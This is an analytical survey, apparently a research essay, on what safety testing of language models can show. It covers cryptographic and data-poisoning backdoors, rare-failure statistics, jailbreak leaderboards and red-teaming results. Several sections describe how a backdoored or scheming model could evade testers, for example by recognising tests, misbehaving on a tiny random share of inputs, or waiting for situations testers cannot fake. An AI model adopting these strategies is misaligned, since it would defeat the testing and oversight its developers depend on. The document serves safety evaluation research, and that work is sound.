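A passive tester, who only draws random inputs from a test distribution, can miss a large risk. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that rarely meets snow in testing but belongs to somebody who lives in a snowy region. Let ε be the share of snowy trips in testing and δ their share in use. If an unsafe car crashes on every snowy trip and never otherwise, the passive tester's expected error is at least

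(δ/4) × (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>

for either this car or one that never crashes.

Suppose one test trip in 10,000 is snowy, half of the owner's trips are, and the tester makes 1,000 trips. There is a 90 per cent chance that none is snowy, in which case the two cars produce identical results. Their true risks are 0 and 50 per cent, so any estimate is then off by at least 25 percentage points on average across the two. Srivastava's proof keeps half of this, which gives a bound of about 11 points.

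This bound doesn't apply to adaptive testers, because a tester who thinks of snow can choose snowy roads. Srivastava's trapdoor construction is meant to stop them too. The model reads two strings, x and y, and misbehaves if f(y) = x. The function f is one-way, meaning easy to compute with its key but hard to reverse without a further secret, the trapdoor. If the strings have 128 bits, a random pair is a trigger with probability 1/2<sup>128</sup>. Someone with the trapdoor can find a matching y for any x, so every input the model receives in use can be a trigger.

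This requires that the tester can't compute f, as Srivastava stresses. Otherwise the tester could choose any y, compute x = f(y) and find a failure in one query.

Even if f is secret, the proof has a gap, because some values of a one-way function may be easy to guess. The RSA function, for example, raises y to a power and keeps the remainder after division by a large number, so f(1) = 1 for any key. A tester could submit the pair (1, 1). A function whose values look random to anyone without the key would close the gap.

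These are worst-case results, and Srivastava doesn't claim that ordinary training produces such models. They also assume that the model gives no sign of the trigger on other inputs. If it does give signs, the tester may be able to use them to find the trigger, as with the matching bits.

### Looking inside the model

Srivastava's remedy is a probe, a program that reads the model's internal state and guesses whether the trigger is active. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of triggers it flags plus the share of other inputs it clears, minus 1. A probe that is right 75 per cent of the time on both has a quality of 0.5. To estimate the risk to within an error r, with a chance of at most η of missing that target, Srivastava's theorem asks for

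18/(γ<sup>2</sup>r<sup>2</sup>) × ln(12/η)

samples. For γ = 0.5, r = 0.01 and η = 5 per cent, that is about 3.9 million samples from deployment, and as many again from testing.

The proof uses an incorrect formula to correct for the probe's mistakes. Suppose a tenth of the inputs in both samples are triggers, and each causes a loss of 1. The true risk is 10 per cent, but with this probe the formula's estimate converges to −3 per cent as the tester collects more samples.

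A tester with random samples from deployment doesn't need the probe for this task. The tester can judge the model's replies to those samples and average the losses. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, about 18,400 samples give the same accuracy and confidence. The advantage here comes from access to deployment inputs. A probe might still help with the search by giving the tester partial scores to follow.

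### Backdoors that no efficient tester can trigger

In Srivastava's trapdoor model, a tester who reads the key from the weights can produce triggers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, had already built a backdoor without this weakness. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company wants to sell approvals to customers, who would make tiny changes to their applications, such as changing the last digits of the amount.

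The company adds a check for a digital signature to the model. The model treats one part of each application as a message and another as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor overrides the model's normal decision and approves the loan. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, which is in the weights, but only someone with the secret key can create a valid one.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient tester can find a single input on which the altered model differs from the original, even if the tester can read all the weights. Seeing other people's signed applications doesn't help, because each signature is valid only for its own message. The tester might notice the signature check, since this construction doesn't hide it, but still couldn't trigger it.

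A second construction also hides the backdoor from inspectors. The company trains a network with one hidden layer and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard, no efficient method can distinguish the result from an honest network. But the trigger is the same secret pattern for every input, so one example reveals it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that someone without the key can efficiently do better than the person who has it, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage.

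Bogdanov and colleagues fix this for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much. Their backdoor is a pattern that the owner can add to any input, changing the input considerably while barely changing the output. The backdoored weights have almost the same distribution as weights without a backdoor, so even someone with unlimited computing power can't reliably tell them apart.

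Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester can find a comparable pair of inputs, although exhaustive search would find one. Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs, and nobody holds the key to them. So a failure can be infeasible to find even if no one planted it. But the theorem doesn't cover ordinary language models, because they learn their first layer.

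### Backdoors planted through training data

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence training only through how they label these examples, such as by pairing trigger inputs with a bad reply. If training can teach the model the trigger rule from those labels, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. Attackers can't use this method to insert a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

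Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, the trigger was a number of at least 512 in one secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models followed the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defenders recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent. The hard rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacked models memorised many of their training examples, but neither they nor the defenders did better than chance on new ones.

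This doesn't solve the tester's search problem, because the defender starts with labelled examples of triggers, and someone who has never seen a trigger has none. Kaneko therefore also tried getting examples from Piccolo, a method that searches a model's internals for likely triggers. The backdoors in this test needed several strings to appear together. Piccolo's examples were good enough for triggers of up to eight strings, but with ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 samples.

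### Defences that don't have to find the trigger

A defender can also wait for a suspicious input and then judge it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game in which an attacker changes a model's answer on a randomly chosen trigger, but can change its answers on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and must say which.

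The defender collects the model's answers on a small random sample of inputs, learns a rule from them, and uses it to predict the answer to the suspicious input. The sample is unlikely to include altered answers, so a difference between the prediction and the model's answer suggests a trigger. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

A defender with unlimited computing power has a chance of error roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the possible models can label in every way. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is 10<sup>−6</sup>, the error is on the order of 0.1 per cent. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. The trigger must also be random, because an attacker who could choose it could hide a backdoor too easily.

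Other defences try to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the model's answers over random changes to the input. This works if the random changes are much larger than the changes needed to trigger the backdoor, but an attacker who knows their size can design a trigger that survives them.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) avoid querying the suspicious input directly. Their example is a program that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, but is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, they choose a random u and use the program to calculate x + u, y − u, and the sum of those two results. All three steps are right about 61 per cent of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of u almost always gives the correct answer.

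They prove similar results for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other functions with a simple structure. The method needs only the model's answers, not its weights. But it depends on a known relation between the correct answers to different inputs, such as x + y = (x + u) + (y − u), and open-ended requests to a language model have no obvious equivalent.

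## What does a search that finds nothing prove?

A tester who can't trigger a backdoor sees every query pass, just as if the model had no backdoor. A null result is a completed search that found no failure. What it proves depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if there was one. If a tester tries all eight prompts, a null result proves that the model has no failures. Most testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so their null results show at best that failures are probably rare.

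### The rule of three

If the failure rate is p, a tester needs about 3/p independent random queries for a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure. Conversely, if n such queries produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

Kaur traces the rule to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the bound is 0.57 per cent. A model that receives a billion such prompts a day could fail on more than five million of them without exceeding that bound.

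"95 per cent confidence" means that if the rate were above the bound, a search of this length would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding nothing. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the bound.

The rule also assumes the trials are independent, but benchmarks often contain many variants of the same prompt, which tend to pass or fail together. As a rough correction, Kaur divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family of variants and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises to 2 per cent.

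The test prompts must also come from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in use, or the tester can miss a large risk, as with the car and the snow. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but they may still resemble real attacks, which Kaur didn't have the data to check.

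Finally, the judge must recognise every failure. If it misses half of them, the true bound is twice as high.

### How much should a null result change our minds?

The rule of three gives a limit on the failure rate, but it doesn't measure how much a null result should change someone's opinion of a model. Kaur measures that with likelihood ratios, which compare how probable a result is under two hypotheses.

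Suppose a model is equally likely to fail on exactly one of the eight prompts or on none. A tester tries five of them at random and finds no failure. A faulty model passes this test with probability 3/8 and a faultless one always passes, so the likelihood ratio is 3/8. The odds that the model is faulty fall from 1:1 to 3:8, and the probability falls from 50 to 27 per cent.

Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model fails at rate p and that it fails at half that rate, because a halved failure rate is a common claim in safety reports. The table shows how strongly the results of 520 independent prompts favour one rate over the other. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis.

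| Rates compared | No failures | Exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 3.78 bits for the lower rate | 2.77 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.375 bits for the lower rate | 0.625 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 0.004 bits for the lower rate | 0.996 bits for the higher rate |

Kaur correctly points out that in the first row a null result is stronger evidence than a failure, but both results favour the lower rate. A model with a 1 per cent failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with half that rate two or three times, so a single failure is fewer than expected at either rate.

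In the last row, a null result changes the odds by only about a quarter of 1 per cent, whereas one failure nearly doubles them. For 520 prompts, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13 per cent.

### When a benchmark is too small

Kaur defines an evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds with a given budget. Rescoring or combining the same replies can't raise it. For null results, the ceiling leads to a boundary rate, below which even the largest affordable benchmark can't provide enough evidence. The boundary is about

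ln(1/τ)/(N(1 − r)),

where N is the largest affordable number of independent trials, r is the lower failure rate divided by the higher one, and τ is the fraction to which a null result must reduce the odds of the higher rate.

With 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the boundary is about 1.4 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. If the higher rate is below that, 100,000 passes in a row reduce the odds by less than half. Requiring a tenfold reduction in the odds raises the boundary to 4.6 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. The choice of r matters less, because comparing the higher rate with a rate of zero would only halve the boundary.

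Kaur derives τ from how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. The null result must then reduce the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 prompts if the higher rate is 1 per cent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 per cent.

Kaur applied this kind of calculation to eight published test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. If a model fails 1 per cent of the time, seven of the suites have at least a 95 per cent chance of catching a failure. If it fails 0.1 per cent of the time, none does, and AdvBench would find nothing 59 per cent of the time.

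Comparing two models takes more prompts. A tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. The eight suites had a 15 to 59 per cent chance of detecting that fall.

These figures reflect the size of the suites, not their quality, because Kaur assumed the failure rates and took only the prompt count from each suite. One suite, XSTest, contributes only safe prompts, which test for unnecessary refusals. Poor reporting may be more troubling, because in a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Without those numbers, readers can't calculate even the rule-of-three bound.

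### Testers who break every model

A skilled tester can get far more evidence from each attempt than a fixed benchmark can. Kaur writes q<sub>1</sub> for the probability that a testing procedure finds a failure in a dangerous model and q<sub>0</sub> for the probability that it finds one in an acceptable model. The likelihood ratio for a null result is then

(1 − q<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − q<sub>0</sub>).

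Suppose a team of experts breaks 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail on an acceptable model as on a dangerous one (0.9/0.1), so a failure to break a model is 3.17 bits of evidence that it is acceptable. If dangerous models fail on 0.1 per cent of a fixed benchmark's prompts and acceptable models on 0.05 per cent, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence.

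Now suppose the team breaks 90 per cent of both kinds of model. The ratio is 1, so neither a null result nor a success provides evidence about whether a model is dangerous, because each is equally likely with either kind. An attack success rate alone therefore can't show how much evidence a null result provides.

A tester with a winning strategy against every dangerous model has q<sub>1</sub> = 1. A null result then rules out a dangerous model completely.

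Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and real ones are hard to measure. To estimate q<sub>1</sub>, a developer can run the procedure on models it knows to be dangerous. Estimating q<sub>0</sub> is harder because it requires models the developer knows to be acceptable. The team's whole campaign also counts as only one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

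Kaur says the most important open question for these results is whether adaptive testing can find rare harms with far fewer than about 1/p queries. Adaptive testing can do so when replies show how close a query is to a failure, as with the matching bits, but not against Srivastava's pattern-free triggers. It is unclear which of these two cases real failures resemble. Kaur suspects that adaptive testing would be less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested and follows a single plan throughout.

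### Forecasting failures from queries that passed

A query can pass a test and still be risky, because the model might fail on it one time in a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for a small set of queries and use the highest values to forecast how high it will be for the worst query in a much larger set.

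The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large or small values. Let p be the elicitation probability of the worst query in a set. For many distributions, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by roughly the same factor.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has an elicitation probability, p, of 6 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one of 123 in a million. The values of −ln p are 12 and 9, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by 0.75. For 100,000 queries, −ln p should be about 5.1, a probability of 0.6 per cent. Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest values in the small set.

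In the main experiments, a language model wrote queries asking for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But across the worst-query experiments, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution was off by a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the main method.

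Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The method can also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries. This chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous, because small risks add up over many queries.

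This improves on counting failures, but in the experiments it extended the search by at most about three orders of magnitude. It also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to the model. A new kind of jailbreak could easily make the forecast wrong.

### Estimating very small probabilities

Measuring an elicitation probability by repeated sampling can take a very large number of samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to reduce that number. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that fails more often, sample replies from that version, and correct the estimate for the difference between the two versions.

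Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.5 in the unsafe one. Each time the unsafe model gives this reply, we count it as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. In 500 samples from the unsafe model, about 250 harmful replies add up to 0.05 of a failure. Dividing by 500 gives the correct probability of 0.0001, whereas 500 samples from the original model would probably have included no harmful replies.

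Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for similar accuracy. They also found that an estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the risk from a slightly different one. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million. The most harmful of 25 rewordings raised it to 28 per cent, although the rewordings weren't designed as attacks.

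Other methods try to estimate much smaller probabilities. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. In the setting where results were easiest to verify, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included, for events with probabilities from 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−9</sup>. But these events depended only on whether particular tokens appeared in the output, and the largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters. An estimate for a subtle harm in a large model is much harder to check.

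Importance sampling has another problem: if the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original can produce, most estimates will be too low. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sampling only from the original model. The method starts many replies at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it copies unfinished replies in groups that have few samples and drops some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that the final estimate is right on average.

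For a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and its estimates varied widely between runs. The method's advantage is that a tester can reuse the samples if the judge later adopts a broader definition of failure. When the experimenters broadened the definition, estimates from the reused samples were about 60 per cent too low for two importance-sampling methods, but within about 2 per cent for the best weighted-ensemble versions.

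Even a specialised estimator can return zero for a failure that exists. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, some methods often estimated exactly zero for the rarest outputs. Another method tended to overestimate, and it scored better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. A developer worried about catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer overestimates. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy", which seems fair given the small models and simple events in many of these tests.

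### Models that can recognise a test

The discussion so far has assumed that a model fails at the same rate in testing as in use when given the same prompts. This may not hold if the model can recognise a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, so a system doesn't need consciousness or desires to behave this way. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses a game to study what tests can show about such a system.

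A company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests. If the tests turn up no insecure code, the company uses the assistant 10,000 times. The assistant has a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write insecure code once it is in use. An aligned assistant always writes secure code.

Suppose first that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1 per cent of the time, whatever the circumstances. It would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so finding no insecure code is excellent evidence that the assistant is aligned.

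If a misaligned assistant can always recognise tests, it writes secure code during every test and insecure code afterwards. A null result is then no evidence about whether the assistant is misaligned, so the probability of misalignment stays at 50 per cent.

In a third case, the assistant can't distinguish tests from real use, but it can choose how often to write insecure code. If it does so with probability x, the expected number of insecure programs in use is

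10,000 × x × (1 − x)<sup>1,000</sup>.

This is highest when x is 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37 per cent chance of passing the tests and, if it passes, later writes roughly ten insecure programs. If the tests find nothing, the probability of misalignment falls from 50 to 27 per cent.

Running more tests doesn't make this null result more convincing. With N tests, the assistant does best by writing each insecure program with probability 1/(N + 1), and for any large N it still passes about 37 per cent of the time. But more tests do limit the damage, since with 10,000 tests, an assistant that passes would write only about one insecure program in every 10,000.

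These figures assume that a misaligned assistant gains nothing from writing secure code in real use. If each secure program is worth even a thousandth as much to it as an insecure one, its best plan under Kovařík and colleagues' formula is never to write insecure code. It would pass every test, and the company would learn nothing about its aims, but it would also do no harm as long as it couldn't tell real use from testing.

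Occasional clues can remove this protection. Suppose 1 per cent of real tasks contain a clue that could never appear in a test. A misaligned assistant does best by writing insecure code only when it sees such a clue, so it passes any number of tests and then writes about 100 insecure programs. Clues that appear only in tests can instead help testers catch the assistant. If most tests contain one, a task without a clue is probably real, so the assistant may risk writing insecure code there and get caught in one of the few tests that lack a clue.

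Kovařík and colleagues present these as simplified models, not predictions. They also note that the judge limits what any test can show, because a strategic assistant would choose kinds of harm the judge doesn't recognise.

### Can red teaming rule out scheming?

Scheming means that a misaligned model intentionally tries to get around its developer's safety measures. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* mainly argues that testers may well catch a scheming model but will struggle to show that a model isn't scheming.

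Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, imagines a developer that wants to block 95 per cent of scheming models but only 10 per cent of the others. A model that isn't scheming must then be about 20 times as likely to pass the tests as one that is. Redwood thinks red teaming might achieve a factor of 2, but that even 10 would be very hard. If the probability that a model is scheming is 20 per cent before the tests, passing them reduces it only to 11 per cent when the factor is 2.

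The factor of 2 is a judgement, though it is close to the 2.7 in Kovařík and colleagues' third case. Redwood supports it with two strategies that a scheming model could use. In one, the model waits for situations that testers would find very hard to fake, such as a million-token record of work at an AI company that includes research published after the model's release. The clues in the coding game pose the same problem.

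The model could also misbehave on a small, arbitrary share of inputs. Suppose it misbehaves once in 100,000 inputs, and the developer runs 1,000 tests before using it a million times. The tests have a 1 per cent chance of catching it, but it will misbehave about ten times in use. The model doesn't need to recognise tests for this strategy to work, but it does need to keep its rate of misbehaviour low and reliable. Redwood thinks it fairly likely that early transformative AI systems could do the necessary reasoning.

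Searching harder may not help. Automated attacks can make many models behave badly whether or not they are scheming. This is Kaur's problem of a tester who breaks every model. Developers could measure the difference between scheming and non-scheming models by deliberately training schemers and testing those too. But Redwood doubts anyone could be confident enough that real schemers would behave like the trained ones.

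Kovařík and colleagues consider some more optimistic views, although they weren't answering Redwood. One is that developers will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real use. Another is that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, will reveal scheming directly. They reply that both depend on how well future methods work on future models, and that a model might learn to mislead interpretability tools as well. They also argue against waiting for more evidence that scheming is an urgent problem, because scheming might go undetected and solutions could take time to develop.

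Redwood's concessions are probably a better reason for optimism. Early scheming models might be careless enough to fall for simple traps, and an attempt to escape could be very incriminating. A strategy of rare misbehavior also fails if the model has only a few chances to cause a catastrophe, because it would have to pass up most of them. Redwood therefore recommends some red teaming, but says a responsible developer in a hurry should put three times as much effort into other ways of controlling a model that might be scheming.

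## How often do testers break current systems, and at what cost?

Testers have found failures in almost every leading language model they have tried, but the outcome of any one test depends heavily on the budget and on what counts as a failure. Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, withstood all 1,500 attacks in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), yet it gave 620 harmful replies in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026). These results are compatible because the leaderboard counted only attacks that work on most requests of a given kind, whereas Franco counted every harmful reply.

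### Hours of expert work

AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. They took 10 minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later, which is the 40-fold difference mentioned earlier. Both tests concerned requests for help with biological misuse. A publicly known attack worked on the first system, but the testers had to develop a new one for the second.

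The time needed to break a model also depends on the kind of request. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes a model that AISI's red team broke in about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different developers, the time ranged from roughly 30 minutes to five hours. Davies, who leads the team, calls hours a "pretty rough metric". These times are for practised experts, and AISI expects novices to need far longer.

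The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attributes these improvements mostly to developers' work on defences. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. Much of the work has gone into extra layers around the model, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations for harmful content. Davies's team also tested these classifiers and worked with Anthropic to fix vulnerabilities to several attacks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

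By December 2025, Davies's team had broken every model it had tried. Digital Watch's later report, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, describes a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, possibly in the same test.

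AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch in July 2026, some within hours. According to Penligent, a vendor that summarises OpenAI's account, the testers had extensive "grey-box" access, which is more than an ordinary user has but less than full access. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, adds defences and tests again, so these particular attacks may no longer work. It also used more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to about 80 years on a single GPU, to search for universal jailbreaks automatically.

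### The price of a universal jailbreak

Timm, Struppek and colleagues, who work with the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, measure robustness in dollars. In June and July 2026 they tested models through the developers' ordinary programming interfaces. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the requests in any one domain.

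They built attacks by combining 67 techniques, most of them from public sources. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and finally on the full set.

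| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3 per cent of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46 and 1.8 per cent. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to either model, and tailored attacks might work even better.

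The average costs in the table are the total spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. The attacker tries each attack on a few requests, checks any promising one on about a hundred, and stops at the first that proves reliable. The estimate allows for successful attacks that are minor variations on each other. In the four domains where the models broke, the estimated cost ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

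FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), makes the two weaker models look slightly worse than they were. It says both broke for under $300, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro only the simple average is that low. It also says $58 bought an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain, but the technical report reports finding no universal jailbreak for that model in biology. All the prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

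### What it means that two models held

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held", meaning that none of the 1,500 attacks worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in any domain. An attack that worked on half the requests would not have counted as a break. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also held.

None of the 1,000 random attacks, drawn from more than 100 million possible combinations, was a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the combinations are universal jailbreaks, but that could still be some 300,000 of them.

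Timm and colleagues also estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for one of these models, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. They give the same figure for every combination of model and domain in which they found nothing, including biology for the two weaker models, so it reflects the size of the search rather than the strength of each model's safeguards. The estimate also applies only to an attacker who searches the way they did. They left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which cost more to run but can be especially effective against the most robust models.

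Errors by the automated judge weaken the result. When Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 replies, they found that it had counted 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of the successful ones. If these error rates held for every attack, an attack would need to work on about 98 per cent of requests to reach the 75 per cent threshold. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67 per cent on average. The errors are probably not spread so evenly, since ten attacks reached the threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3, but the judge could well have missed a universal jailbreak.

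The ranking of the models is more convincing than the claim that two of them withstood the attacks. The judge's error rates were similar for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models with enough successful attacks to compare. The human check found no successful attacks in 200 randomly chosen replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Judge error cannot easily explain the difference between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none.

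### Counting every harmful reply

Franco measured how often an automated attacker can get a harmful answer to a given request. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from privacy violations to cybercrime. An open-weight language model without safety training ran the attacks through the target's programming interface, with no human expert involved. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed every apparent success, and at least four had to agree that the reply was harmful.

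Franco tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 first and added Fable 5.1 some months later. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over many prompts, guided by the replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting of one prompt | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| A single persuasive prompt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
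| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The second row covers a different part of the request set for each model, so it is a rough comparison. An "attempt" in the first two rows can include many prompts.

Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable". This is fair if the tester will accept any failure, because working through thousands of requests will produce hundreds of harmful replies. A tester who wants the answer to one particular request is much less likely to succeed, since the strongest attack against every model failed on more than 91 per cent of requests.

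Success rates also vary widely by topic. With the guided search and the persuasive prompt combined, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time overall but 45.6 per cent of the time on requests about psychological manipulation. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, where attacks succeeded 26.7 per cent of the time, while attacks on Fable 5 succeeded only three times on that topic. A tester who knows a model's weak topics therefore needs far fewer attempts to succeed.

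Fable 5.1 did worse overall than the model it replaced, so a newer version isn't necessarily safer. Some of the difference may be because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer model. However, the guided search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2 to 5.5 per cent, which a stronger attacker wouldn't explain. Franco considers the direction of the overall change well supported but its exact size uncertain.

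Refusals also complicate the comparison. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44 per cent of the attempts in the first and third rows of the table, compared with 9 per cent for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got an answer, the guided search succeeded about equally often on the two models, at 9.7 and 10.1 per cent. Franco infers that much of Fable 5's advantage against this attack comes from declining to answer. But an empty reply is a failed attempt for an attacker, so the rates in the table are the better measure of risk. The rates among answered attempts matter more to a developer who plans to make the model refuse less.

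### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Fixed disguises almost never worked in Franco's study, but many of the leaderboard's attacks broke Grok 4.5 even though they were also fixed in advance. The strength of the target seems to matter a great deal, and combining several techniques in one attack, as the leaderboard does, may too.

A test that uses only fixed attacks can also make a model look much safer than it is. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models' robustness from 0 to 100. Gemini 3 scored about 95 on two sets of fixed attacks but 20 on PAIR, which adapts to the model's replies. Grok 4.1 scored at least 97 on the fixed attacks and 38 on PAIR. Claude 4.5 did well on both kinds of attack, scoring 96 on PAIR.

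The open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B did even better, scoring 99 on PAIR. It can still be misused, because anyone can download and alter it. AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and that users can switch off any additional monitoring.

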